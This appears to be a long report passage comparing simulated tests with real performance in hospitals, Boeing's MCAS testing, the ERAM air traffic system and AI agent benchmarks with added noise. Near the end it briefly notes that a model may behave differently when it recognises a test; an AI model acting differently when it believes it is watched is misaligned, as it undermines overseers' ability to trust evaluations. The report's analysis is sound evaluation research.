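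Encouraging but narrow evidence links better scores to less harm. Researchers reviewed 1,000 adult admissions at five community hospitals between 2008 and 2010, counted preventable injuries from medicines, and compared the rates with each hospital's Leapfrog score. Every 5% increase in score went with a 43% lower rate of preventable injury (95% confidence interval 12% to 63%), or about four fewer injuries per 100 admissions. When the researchers also counted errors that could have caused injury but did not, the link was no longer statistically significant.

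Although the study covered a thousand admissions, it compared only five hospitals and therefore only five scores. A hospital that sets up its warnings carefully probably takes care in other ways too, which could also prevent injuries. The effect also seems far too large to come from on-screen warnings alone, since four 5% increases in a score would, taken literally, prevent almost 90% of these injuries. The study supports the idea that hospitals with better scores are safer, but not that raising a score by a given amount will prevent a given number of injuries.

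### Hazards in new hospital units

Hospitals also use simulation to look for faults in a building or a way of working before patients arrive. They call these faults latent safety threats, which the Society for Simulation in Healthcare (2026) describes as weaknesses that often go unnoticed until they combine with other failures. The usual method is in situ simulation, in which staff treat mannequins or actors in the place where they will work.

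*Qualitative analysis of latent safety threats uncovered by in situ simulation-based operations* (Dadiz, Riccio and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a new intensive care unit for newborns in Rochester, New York. The new unit had single rooms instead of open bays and twice the floor space of the old one. About 100 people took part, most of them staff who would work there, and actors played the families. In each of nine sessions, teams looked after five babies with routine needs, then faced an unexpected emergency.

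In one session, a baby's heart slowed and the nurse pressed the emergency button. The doctor and another practitioner were around the corner in a glass-walled room for writing notes, and heard nothing because nobody had installed alarms in the staff work areas. A colleague ran to fetch them, but they could not hear her through the glass either. A list of test questions would not have revealed this problem, nor would an inspection of the alarm system, which was working as designed.

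The sessions uncovered 305 threats. A year after the move, the hospital had resolved 276 of them, was still working on ten, and had found only workarounds for the other 19. *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* (Moussa, Larone Juneau and colleagues, 2025) describes similar sessions in Montreal with 108 staff and 24 parents, most of whom had previously had a baby in intensive care. Those sessions uncovered 89 threats, including portable devices that did not receive alarms and doors that blocked the way to the resuscitation area when open. The hospital resolved 68 of them before the move.

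Neither study shows how many of these threats would have harmed a baby. The Rochester team checked whether the hospital had fixed each problem, but not whether any of them had caused an incident. The Montreal team asked staff how prepared they felt after the move, and only 7% replied. *‘Everybody’s voice is important’* reports interviews with staff a month after another hospital's move. They said the simulation had helped them settle in and learn things like the different alarm sounds, but the interviews don't provide a count of accidents either.

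A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because when a hospital fixes a problem that a simulation predicted, the prediction can no longer be tested. Once the hospital has put an alarm in the glass-walled room, nobody can find out how often a doctor there would have missed an emergency without it.

Knight, MacGloin and colleagues came closest to checking this in *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (2018). Between 2008 and 2015, a children's intensive care unit in London held 201 simulation sessions, which exposed 44 threats. The researchers compared those threats with 1,946 real incidents that staff had reported, including some from the year before the sessions began.

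Some of the safety threats found in simulations later occurred with real patients. In a simulation of severe bleeding, staff collected the wrong unit of blood and had trouble reaching the blood transfusion technician. Before the team repeated the exercise, a real child received blood meant for another patient. Later reports described difficulty reaching the technician in real emergencies. The simulations also revealed shortages of breathing-monitor tubing and heart-monitor paper, and both shortages recurred on the real unit even though the hospital had tried to fix them.

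Overall, though, only ten of the 44 threats matched a reported incident. Knight and colleagues see this as a strength, because simulation found problems that the reporting system missed. It could also mean that many of the threats were unlikely to cause an incident. Both explanations are probably partly true. Staff report only a minority of incidents, and the hospital fixed many of the threats before they could cause one.

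The match is even weaker in the other direction. Only 24 of the 1,946 incidents, about 1%, resembled a threat that a simulation had exposed, and at least half of those happened before the simulation. Most of the incidents the researchers could classify involved medicines, often errors in records or spilled drugs. The simulations concentrated on emergencies, so they were unlikely to find everyday record-keeping errors. A hospital that simulates only emergencies therefore learns little about its routine mistakes, even if it holds many sessions.

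Safety threats that hospitals find in simulations but leave unfixed offer a fairer test. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* reports that staff in 15 New Zealand hospitals had resolved only 28% of 278 threats after three months. They fixed problems with equipment and room layouts more often than problems with teamwork or organisation. If researchers tracked incidents involving the remaining 200 or so threats, they could estimate how often threats found in simulations lead to real incidents, without asking anyone to leave a danger in place on purpose.

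### Ranking people and finding hazards

The studies of clinicians and the studies of new units both compare simulation with real work, but success at one kind of prediction does not imply success at the other. Any doctor sitting in the glass-walled room described earlier would have missed the alarm, however skilled or careful. Scoring doctors there on response time would have shown no difference between them, and therefore no correlation with their work elsewhere. The simulation correctly exposed a danger to patients, even though it would have been useless for ranking doctors.

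A simulator can also predict clinicians' results without revealing problems in their workplace. For example, a dexterity test on plastic tissue might rank surgeons in the same order as their results in the operating theatre. But the test doesn't involve the theatre's blood fridge, so it can't show whether the right blood is stocked there.

Ranking people also takes more evidence than finding hazards. To rank people, an organiser has to give them comparable cases, score them consistently and test enough of them to calculate a correlation. Chance differences between cases count as noise. One team may be enough to find a hazard, and an odd event that would distort a ranking may be the session's most valuable result. Kaba and Barnes (2019), in *Commissioning simulations to test new healthcare facilities*, describe the aim of such sessions as examining the process of care, not its outcome. But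 seeing a hazard once doesn't show how often it would occur, so the organisers still have to judge whether it would happen every week or once in ten years.

A hospital can check for a missing alarm by inspecting the wiring, but a hazard that depends on how people behave is harder to check. If three of ten nurses in a mock ward approve a dangerous draft, the hospital learns that its nurses can make that mistake, but not how often they would make it on a real shift. The trauma game suggests that the true rate could be very different from 30%.

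A hospital choosing between two prescribing agents needs to know whether agents that do better on the mock ward also do better on real ones. A correlation of 0.5 among doctors cannot establish that, because doctors differ in skill and experience, while two agents may differ mainly in how they connect to the hospital's records. The Leapfrog study is the closest model for checking this, since it compared systems and counted injuries, but a check on agents would need many more than five hospitals.

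## Aviation tests compared with what happened in service

Hospitals rarely learn whether a hazard found in a simulator would have hurt a patient. Aviation is more likely to find out, because flight recorders and accident investigators document what crews faced, sometimes to the second. Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, Boeing's simulator tests left out alarms that pilots later faced in two crashes that killed 346 people. ERAM, a US air traffic control system, passed its laboratory tests but then attached flight data to the wrong aircraft at the first centres to use it. Pilots and controllers had to supervise these systems and step in when they went wrong, although neither system was an AI agent.

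### How Boeing tested MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing's remedy included software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how MCAS worked.

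MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A sensor measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the aircraft had two of these sensors but MCAS used only one on each flight. One faulty sensor could therefore start the cycle and keep it going.

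Boeing had pilots respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in an engineering simulator to judge how dangerous one would be. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, because it wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever the cause. In flight, however, a faulty sensor also sets off other warnings.

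| What the pilots notice | Boeing's simulator test | The two crashes and an earlier Lion Air flight |
|---|---|---|
| A wheel beside them turns as the stabiliser moves | Yes | Yes |
| The control column gets heavier | Yes | Yes |
| The nose drops | Yes | Yes |
| The column shakes to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| An alert says the two airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| An alert says the two altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

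Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with switching off the electric motor and adjusting the stabiliser by hand. According to the House committee, Boeing expected this to take about four seconds, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. An international panel of regulators later found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots react.

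On these assumptions, Boeing rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A more serious rating would have required stronger safeguards, such as a second sensor.

### The warning Boeing already had

Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption from simulator tests in 2012. Two of its pilots each dealt with a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One recognised it and responded in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The engineer who described the session to colleagues asked whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough.

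Two pilots are far too few to estimate how often a crew would react too slowly, and the turn was more demanding than the flights that later crashed. But they were company pilots in a planned session, without the extra alarms, so there was little reason to expect airline crews to react faster. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or its customers about it. The MAX programme's chief engineer said he first heard of the result in 2020, while preparing for his committee interview.

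In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power over the stabiliser. Pilots reassessed the danger in a motion simulator, but the danger rating stayed the same. The simulator's realistic motion could not make up for the missing alarms.

That June, a Boeing engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down immediately on either flight that crashed. A simulator session with a faulty sensor could have corrected this belief before anyone relied on it. Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than one. Indonesian investigators later tested repeated activations in a MAX simulator and found that after two with no response from the pilot, the column was too heavy to move.

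### What the crews faced

The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with flight data from the two crashes and from the flight just before the first crash, when a different crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft. The table also uses details from the House committee.

| | Earlier Lion Air flight | Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
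| First automatic nose-down movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Number of activations | Several | More than 20 | 4 |
| Main response | Switched off the motor and adjusted the stabiliser by hand | Countered each movement with the switches | Apparently switched off the motor, then switched it back on |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed after 13 minutes, killing 189 | Crashed after 6 minutes, killing 157 |

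On Lion Air 610, the captain's control column began shaking during take-off. The first officer asked a controller what altitude the radar showed, and later asked about the speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, but MCAS pushed the nose down again about five seconds after they finished. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. After they retracted the flaps again, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew kept countering it, but did not fully counter the last few activations.

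The Ethiopian flight began similarly. The captain's column shook, the instruments disagreed and a general caution alert came on. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain partly reversed the movement. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed that second movement, but the nose still tended to drop.

The two pilots then discussed the switches that turn off the motor, and the flight data suggest they used them. This stopped MCAS but also kept the pilots from using the motor to restore the balance, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up adjustments, which suggests the motor was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

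None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. That crew dealt with several activations before switching off the motor, and when they switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once.

The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, so we cannot separate the effect of the alarms from the effect of not knowing about the system. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, with a list of nine possible signs of a faulty sensor. The FAA left out the name MCAS because it thought an unfamiliar system might confuse pilots in an emergency. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was badly out of balance. Knowing the procedure was not enough if the pilots needed time to work out that it applied.

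A better simulation also might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had already seen one of its pilots take too long to respond under easier conditions, and it kept relying on pilots to respond quickly.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020. According to the FAA's summary of its review (2020), MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is a stronger remedy than measuring reaction times more accurately, because a slow crew should still survive.

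The later tests also involved ordinary airline pilots. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico took part in workload and human factors tests in December 2019, which examined how they used the flight deck in realistic situations. In September 2020, regulators from the US, Canada, Brazil and the European Union finished a joint evaluation at London Gatwick, using airline crews with varying experience of the MAX. The regulators judged the design changes suitable for use and the proposed training acceptable.

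These crews were more like the people who would fly the aircraft, and nobody was in danger. But by 2020 they had presumably all heard of MCAS, so the sessions could not show how an unsuspecting crew would respond.

The review found that, in extremely rare circumstances, a flight control computer could move the stabiliser wrongly for reasons unrelated to the sensor, and the pilots would have had to step in quickly. The FAA credits a review of the safety analysis with finding this fault, but Reuters reported in June 2019 that a simulator test had revealed it. Boeing corrected it by changing the software so that the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other and stop wrong commands. The FAA then had the new design tested repeatedly for failures until August 2020.

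Simulator tests missed another fault. In January 2020, both flight control computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after a software update, even though the same software had started without trouble in simulators. The fault appeared before any passengers were on board.

The NTSB had asked the FAA for broader changes in 2019. It wanted manufacturers of all airliners to consider every alarm that might accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop proven methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which told the FAA to have manufacturers evaluate new airliners with pilots of varying experience from the airlines expected to fly them. Tests with representative pilots can still give misleading results if the pilots know what is coming.

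### Why an announced emergency is easier

One of the tests after the crashes may have had that problem. In July 2019, FAA pilots used a simulator to check whether crews could react quickly enough to the faulty software. Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing 'inappropriately coached' FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020) reports that Senate investigators concluded Boeing had "inappropriately coached" the pilots. WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review* reports that the investigators considered this a breach of the test's rules and accused Boeing and the FAA of deciding the outcome in advance. Coaching defeats the purpose of a reaction test even if the pilot does everything else honestly, because reaction time includes the time spent working out what has gone wrong.

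Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) measured the effect of surprise in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. Airlines already trained and tested pilots on all three. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as they usually appear in training and at unexpected moments.

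When the emergencies came as they did in training, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. The same pilots took part in both conditions, so a difference in skill between groups cannot explain the result. Casner and colleagues concluded that routine training may teach pilots to carry out a response without teaching them to recognise when they need it.

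Eighteen pilots are enough to show a large effect but not to estimate how often airline crews would fail. The pilots also knew they were in a simulator and probably expected something to go wrong. An engine failure could surprise a pilot more on an ordinary flight, after years without one.

An announced test overstates readiness because it removes the early steps of the task. A pilot has to notice that something is wrong, choose the right procedure and carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots notice the problem in time in 90% of cases, choose the right procedure in 70% of the cases they notice, and carry it out correctly in 95% of the cases where they choose it. The chance of getting all three right is:

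0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60

If the instructor announces the emergency, the pilot skips the first two steps and the success rate rises to 95%. More practice at the procedure could raise that to 100%, but the success rate without a warning would still be only 63%.

Several alarms at once make the second step harder. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alarms can narrow pilots' attention and delay their response, or lead them to deal with the wrong problem first. It compares the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked the airspeed probes. The pilots in Boeing's simulator test could therefore recognize the failure more easily, because they were there to assess one and it came without its confusing alarms.

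Nurses on the mock ward would likewise have an easier task if the hospital told them to expect wrong doses. The hospital could tell them only that drafts may contain errors, without saying which kind or when, but even that would make the nurses more alert than usual.

### ERAM in the laboratory and at the first centres

The problems with ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization), the system that US controllers use to manage high-altitude traffic, were mostly unsurprising because the laboratory lacked much of the equipment and traffic that ERAM would have to handle. *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2012) examines what went wrong.

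ERAM cost $2.1 billion and replaced a system that had been developed over 40 years. The FAA planned to have it in all 20 of its high-altitude control centres by the end of 2010. ERAM first had to pass tests at the FAA's Technical Center, and the government would pay to fix any problems found after that.

The laboratory tested the basic software but did not fully test how ERAM would combine data from several radars, exchange information with other computer systems or manage many sectors of airspace at once. The FAA also did not sufficiently test the tracker, which works out where each aircraft is and displays it to the controller. The agency did not require a thorough trial with live traffic and working controllers before accepting the system.

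Salt Lake City and Seattle were the first two centres to use ERAM continuously, starting in October and December 2010. Controllers there found problems, although ERAM had passed its tests.

| What went wrong at the first centres | What the laboratory had left out or tested too little |
|---|---|
| Flight data appeared beside the wrong aircraft | The tracker |
| Aircraft that did not exist appeared on the screen | The tracker and links between radars |
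| Controllers had trouble handing aircraft to colleagues or other centres | Several sectors and links to other systems |
| Controllers had to re-enter data by hand | Controllers managing live traffic |

The table's pairing of faults with gaps in the tests is an inference, because the Inspector General does not trace each fault to a particular gap. The Inspector General does say that insufficient testing of the tracker could have contributed, and that another air traffic system with the same tracking software had similar problems.

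The last row describes a software fault that created new chances for human error. When ERAM attached data to the wrong aircraft, a controller had to retype the details, sometimes for several aircraft, which took attention away from keeping aircraft apart. A laboratory could have counted the wrong labels, but it would have needed busy controllers to find out how correcting the labels affected their other work.

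The main system and its backup, which ran the same software, also sometimes failed together, each time causing a brief loss of air traffic control. Many controllers and technicians therefore wanted the FAA to keep a separate backup built differently, and the FAA took steps to do so.

The centres had some protection because they introduced ERAM gradually. They started with runs of four to eight hours during the quiet shift on weekdays, then tried 48-hour runs at weekends before using it all the time. During this period they could return to the old system, as Salt Lake City did for several hours in November 2011 after a critical failure. The gradual introduction resembles the supervised pilot of the prescribing agent, except that the centres were still finding faults that the FAA might have caught earlier.

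Using a system only at quiet times can also give a misleading picture of whether it is ready. In April 2012, the FAA announced that its Houston centre had begun initial operations with ERAM, but software problems kept controllers there from using it during the day or at peak times. A hospital that tried its agent only at night could wrongly conclude that it was ready for busier hours.

Better tests alone would not have solved every problem, because managers also ignored results they already had. In 2008, ERAM passed its acceptance tests at Salt Lake City eight months early, but with more problem reports than expected. In early 2011, an independent team found 17 hazards and judged the system "not operationally ready for national deployment". The FAA declared it ready for more centres anyway, then cancelled the plan after a joint group of FAA staff and controllers called for a halt. The Inspector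 General also found that senior programme officials had withheld bad news from their superiors.

While testing an emergency software update in November 2011, the FAA discovered a critical defect that had been in ERAM for at least a year. The defect could have caused failures at one or more of the centres about to start using the system. The FAA moved the first two centres back to an earlier version while it waited for fixes. The delay in finding the defect shows that software can run for many hours without meeting the conditions that make it fail.

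The FAA finished installing ERAM in March 2015, more than four years later than first planned. *Audit Reports* notes that subsequent failures again raised doubts about the system's reliability.

### Which error each test made

The cases involve four different errors, and each has its own remedy.

| Test | Error | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's test of MCAS | Wrong scenario | Simulate the faulty sensor with all its alarms |
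| Boeing's 2012 session with its own pilots | Wrong users | Add airline crews with varying experience |
| ERAM's laboratory tests | Missing context | Connect the other systems and use realistic traffic |
| The 2019 reaction test and routine pilot training | Lost surprise | Don't reveal what will happen or when |

The second row has the weakest evidence, because nobody put Boeing's pilots and airline crews through the same MCAS failure. It is unclear how much their results would have differed. The unrealistic scenario was probably a more serious problem than the choice of pilots, since even a perfect sample of airline pilots would not have heard the alarms that Boeing left out of the test.

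The remedies can also conflict. Adding more alarms and a realistic workload makes a session more useful, but the session takes longer to prepare, and airline crews who hear about it from colleagues will know what to expect. A hospital could make its sessions less predictable by writing several versions of each scenario and including some shifts in which nothing goes wrong.

None of this helps if the organisation explains away a bad result. Boeing had a bad result when a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and the FAA had one when a team judged ERAM unready. A hospital could reduce this risk by deciding before the first session which results would delay the agent's release, and by giving that decision to someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date.

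## How realistic the simulation has to be

Realism costs money, so anyone planning a simulation has to decide which parts of the job to reproduce. Boeing's motion simulator, for example, moved like an aircraft but left out the alarms that crews later faced. A few research teams have run much the same test at two levels of realism. The simpler versions revealed many of the mistakes people make when reading or operating a screen, but were worse at exposing problems that depend on timing or real consequences.

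*Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends replacing the term "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and paying more attention to the second. These terms are close to physical and functional fidelity. Bluebird's researchers were checking functional fidelity when they checked that their simulated aircraft followed the same paths as the training college's.

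### What people learn in simple simulators

Most research on fidelity has measured whether people learn more in a realistic simulator, rather than whether a test finds more faults. People seem to learn little more from elaborate simulators than from simple ones. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies of medical simulators, in which trainees were learning to listen to the heart and lungs, perform surgical techniques or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both simple and elaborate simulators helped, and the average difference between them was 1% to 2%.

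People in aviation have argued for decades about how realistic a simulator has to be, and mostly about whether it has to move. *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* reports that about 80% of the roughly 800 training devices the FAA had qualified could move in all six directions. An industry body says motion adds 25% to the cost of renting a simulator. De Winter, Dodou and Mulder pooled 24 studies of pilots who had trained with or without motion. *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* gives their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. A *d* above 0.8 usually counts as large.

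| Studies included | Benefit of training with motion (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes | 0.07 |
| Responses to disturbances, such as gusts or engine failure | 0.84 |
| Helicopter flying | 0.86 |
| Pilots later tested in a simulator with the same motion | 1.19 |
| Pilots later tested in a real aircraft | 0.10 |

The last two rows suggest that testing in a moving simulator exaggerates the benefit of training there. But the rows come from different experiments, and Bürki-Cohen and colleagues warn that the studies span four decades of very different equipment. AVweb's *Simulator Training* quotes the meta-analysis as finding "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft", but adds that motion seems to matter for beginners learning to handle disturbances.

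A later experiment also gave mixed results. Zaal and colleagues trained 61 non-airline pilots with no motion, one of two levels of ordinary simulator motion, or the much larger motion of a NASA simulator. All the pilots then flew the same tasks with the NASA simulator's full motion. The type of training affected where they touched down and how quickly they pressed the pedals after an engine failure, but some differences were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

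A flight simulator may still need motion for some tests. In experiments that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe, pilots reacted more slowly to an engine failure when the motion was off, even though they knew the failure was coming. The delay was too small to make them control the aircraft less effectively, and the skills they learned without motion carried over when it was switched on. But a test of how quickly pilots notice a failing engine would give a different result with the motion off.

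A seat on a vibrating floor was much less realistic than full motion, but the vibration was enough to alert the pilots. A test of an AI agent could save money in the same way, by reproducing only the signals that people act on.

### Screenshots and a mock resuscitation room

*Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity* (2024) provides some of the most direct evidence on finding faults. Marcilly, Monkman and colleagues tested a monitor that uses the heartbeat to estimate how much pain a patient is in. The participants were 15 anaesthetists and 15 nurses, recruited mainly through a hospital in Lille and paid €150 each. They trained on the monitor beforehand, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone.

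Each person worked through five scenarios in an ordinary office and five equivalent ones in a mock resuscitation room, with the order varied between people. In the office, they looked at screenshots, plus a video in one scenario, and said what they would do. In the mock room, which smelled of disinfectant like a real one, they used the real monitor and treated a mannequin while alarms interrupted them.

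| | Office | Mock resuscitation room |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 12 | 12 |
| Moderate errors | 5 | 2 |
| All errors, out of 240 opportunities | 17 | 14 |
| Different types of error | 5 | 4 |

The office test therefore found at least as many errors as the expensive one. Some of its three additional errors may not have come from faults in the monitor, since Marcilly and colleagues suggest that paper mock-ups can themselves cause confusion. There were also too few errors for a statistical test.

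The comparison favoured the cheaper method in two ways. The task was mainly to interpret a display, which looked much the same on paper as on the device, and participants did not have to adjust medicines or coordinate with colleagues. The researchers had also listed eight likely errors in advance and written the scenarios to provoke them. Neither version revealed an error outside that list, so the study provides little evidence about which is better at finding unexpected errors. It also has no results from real wards with which to judge which error count was more accurate.

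### Thinking aloud and seeing a patient

Screenshots cannot reproduce timing. In a study published in 2012, researchers tested a tool that put clinical prediction rules (formulas for estimating how likely an illness is) into the electronic record used in primary care. Eight practitioners first worked through scripted cases while saying aloud what they were thinking. In a second phase, which the researchers called "near-live", eight practitioners used the tool while responding to video clips of patient actors. No real patient's care depended on the result in either phase.

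The think-aloud sessions produced mainly complaints about navigation and workflow, which accounted for over 90% of the problems that practitioners raised. The near-live sessions showed when and how much they used the tool:

- Visits lasted about 12 minutes, of which practitioners spent 12.2%, or roughly a minute and a half, on the tool.
- In 71% of cases, they activated the prediction rule only after half the visit had passed.
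- They accepted the tool 82% of the time when it was offered, but completed every part of it in only 53% of cases.

The first phase could hardly have revealed that the tool was activated late in the visit, because practitioners were thinking aloud about written cases and not seeing patients. Late activation matters because good advice may make no difference once the doctor has decided what to do. But the near-live sessions could not easily show what practitioners were thinking when they skipped part of the tool, because they were busy with the patient.

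The results cannot show which phase found more, because one produced comments and the other produced times and completion rates. The researchers also used the findings from each phase to improve the tool. In a later test of a similar tool for emergency departments, they fixed the problems from the think-aloud phase before starting the near-live phase. In the near-live phase, participants switched between screens less often and had the information they needed, but still disagreed about when the tool should appear.

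### A mobile patient record in the laboratory and on the ward

In *Is it Worth the Hassle?*, Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues (2004) compared testing in a mock hospital ward with testing in a real one. They had built a prototype patient record for a handheld computer that changed its display as the nurse moved between rooms. Six nurses used it in a laboratory with two furnished wards, a hallway and students playing the patients. Six others used it during their morning rounds at a Danish hospital, where a mistake could have affected a patient.

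| Problems found in either place | Mock ward | Real ward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 critical | 8 | 7 |
| 19 serious | 18 | 10 |
| 10 cosmetic | 10 | 6 |
| **37 in total** | **36** | **23** |
| Person-hours spent | 34 | 65 |

Testing in the mock ward revealed more problems than testing in the hospital, in about half the working time. This was partly because the sessions were longer, lasting 20 to 40 minutes compared with an average of 15 in the hospital. The nurses in the mock ward also had set tasks that covered the whole system. None of the hospital nurses happened to use the note-taking feature, so the researchers could not find any faults in it there.

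Some of the additional problems may not matter in practice. Most of the laboratory nurses had trouble finding somewhere to put the device's pen between tasks, but the hospital nurses used their fingers instead of the pen. Kjeldskov and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory could have produced such false alarms, but their data can't show how many.

The one problem found only in the hospital was serious. Some nurses were unsure whether the system had correctly saved their entries. The researchers attribute this to the nurses doing real work, where errors could not be tolerated. A nurse in a laboratory has little reason to worry whether an invented patient's blood pressure has been saved.

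A count of problems also doesn't show how common each one was. The way the screen changed with their location confused all six nurses in the hospital test, but only one in the laboratory test. Both tests count as having found this problem, but the laboratory test alone would have made it look like one person's difficulty. For a hospital deciding what to fix first, that may be a worse error than missing a cosmetic fault.

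The laboratory had beds, patients and rooms to walk between, so the study did not compare a cheap test with an expensive one. Its results are better evidence for building a good mock ward than for giving users screenshots.

The paper started a long argument. Ten years later, *Was it Worth the Hassle?* (Kjeldskov and Skov, 2014) reviewed that argument and found 16 studies comparing laboratory and field tests, none of which had tried to replicate the original. Some found no difference in the number of problems, while another found additional problems in the field. One field test took twice as long as its laboratory counterpart, and another almost three times as long.

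Even the definition of "the field" varied between studies. One used a moving train, another used the area outside a research centre, and *It's Worth the Hassle!* used a school warehouse that resembled a workplace. Other critics argued that counting faults misses much of what matters in real life, such as how use changes with the seasons. Kjeldskov and Skov largely came to agree, and concluded that researchers should ask when and how to go into the field, not whether to. They also called for longer field studies, because a short session cannot show how people adapt to a system over months.

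### Making an agent's surroundings less tidy

Since an agent's test environment is mostly software, researchers can make it less tidy without building anything physical. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used records of real conversations to list common disturbances. Tools failed, returned incomplete data or gave wrong facts, and users were vague, contradicted themselves or changed the subject. The researchers then added these disturbances to existing benchmarks and ran 24 models with and without them. The table shows success rates for four of the models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

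| Model | Original test | With tool problems | With user problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87% | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 57% | 65% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% |

Qwen3-Max scored 17 points higher than o3 on the original test but one point lower when tools malfunctioned. A hospital choosing between them based on the original test would have seen a clear winner when there may not be one. Differences of a few points under the noisy conditions could be due to chance, but the loss of a 17-point lead is harder to attribute to it.

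The size of the falls in performance is less informative, because Wang and colleagues used a language model to generate the disturbances and adjusted its instructions to do as much damage as possible while keeping each task solvable. The types of disturbance came from real use, but their severity came from this adjustment. Disturbances in an ordinary office would probably do less harm, and newer models may cope better. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), a simpler test in which tools failed at random, a 10% failure rate still lowered performance noticeably at every level of difficulty.

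Testers can also base simulations on real work. For *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 200 tasks from sessions on a commercial agent platform, including the earlier conversation and the files the user had at the time. They then introduced problems such as missing software, unreliable networks and distracting files. Almost 80% of the tasks combined at least two broad kinds of work, such as searching the web and editing a document. In tests of five agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and four models, how well an agent coped with these problems depended on both the framework and the model. A hospital therefore can't assume a model will be equally robust in every product built on it.

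None of these tests includes people or compares its results with field performance. They show that the tidiness of the environment changes an agent's score, but not how untidy it would need to be for the score to be accurate. A more realistic environment may also change how a model behaves by making the test harder to recognise, which the next section covers.

### Seven kinds of realism on the mock ward

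The hospital with the prescribing agent could use these findings to decide what to include in its simulation. The costs below are rough judgements because hardly anyone has published the cost of adding a single feature.

| Feature | Failure that disappears without it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untidy records | Agent drafts from missing, old or contradictory data | High with real records, moderate if staff damage invented ones |
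| Real access rights | Agent can't open a record it needs, or can change one it shouldn't | Moderate: IT staff copy the hospital's permissions into a test system |
| Interruptions | Nurse loses track and approves a half-checked draft | Low: someone rings phones and sets off alarms |
| Competing tasks | Nurse skims or postpones drafts because other patients are waiting | Moderate to high: more patient actors and longer sessions |
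| Slow responses | Staff give up waiting and prescribe without the agent | Very low: a programmed delay |
| Colleagues who disagree | Nurse gives in to someone who trusts a wrong draft | Low: one person with a script |
| Consequences for error | Staff double-check or avoid an agent they don't trust | Impossible to include fully |

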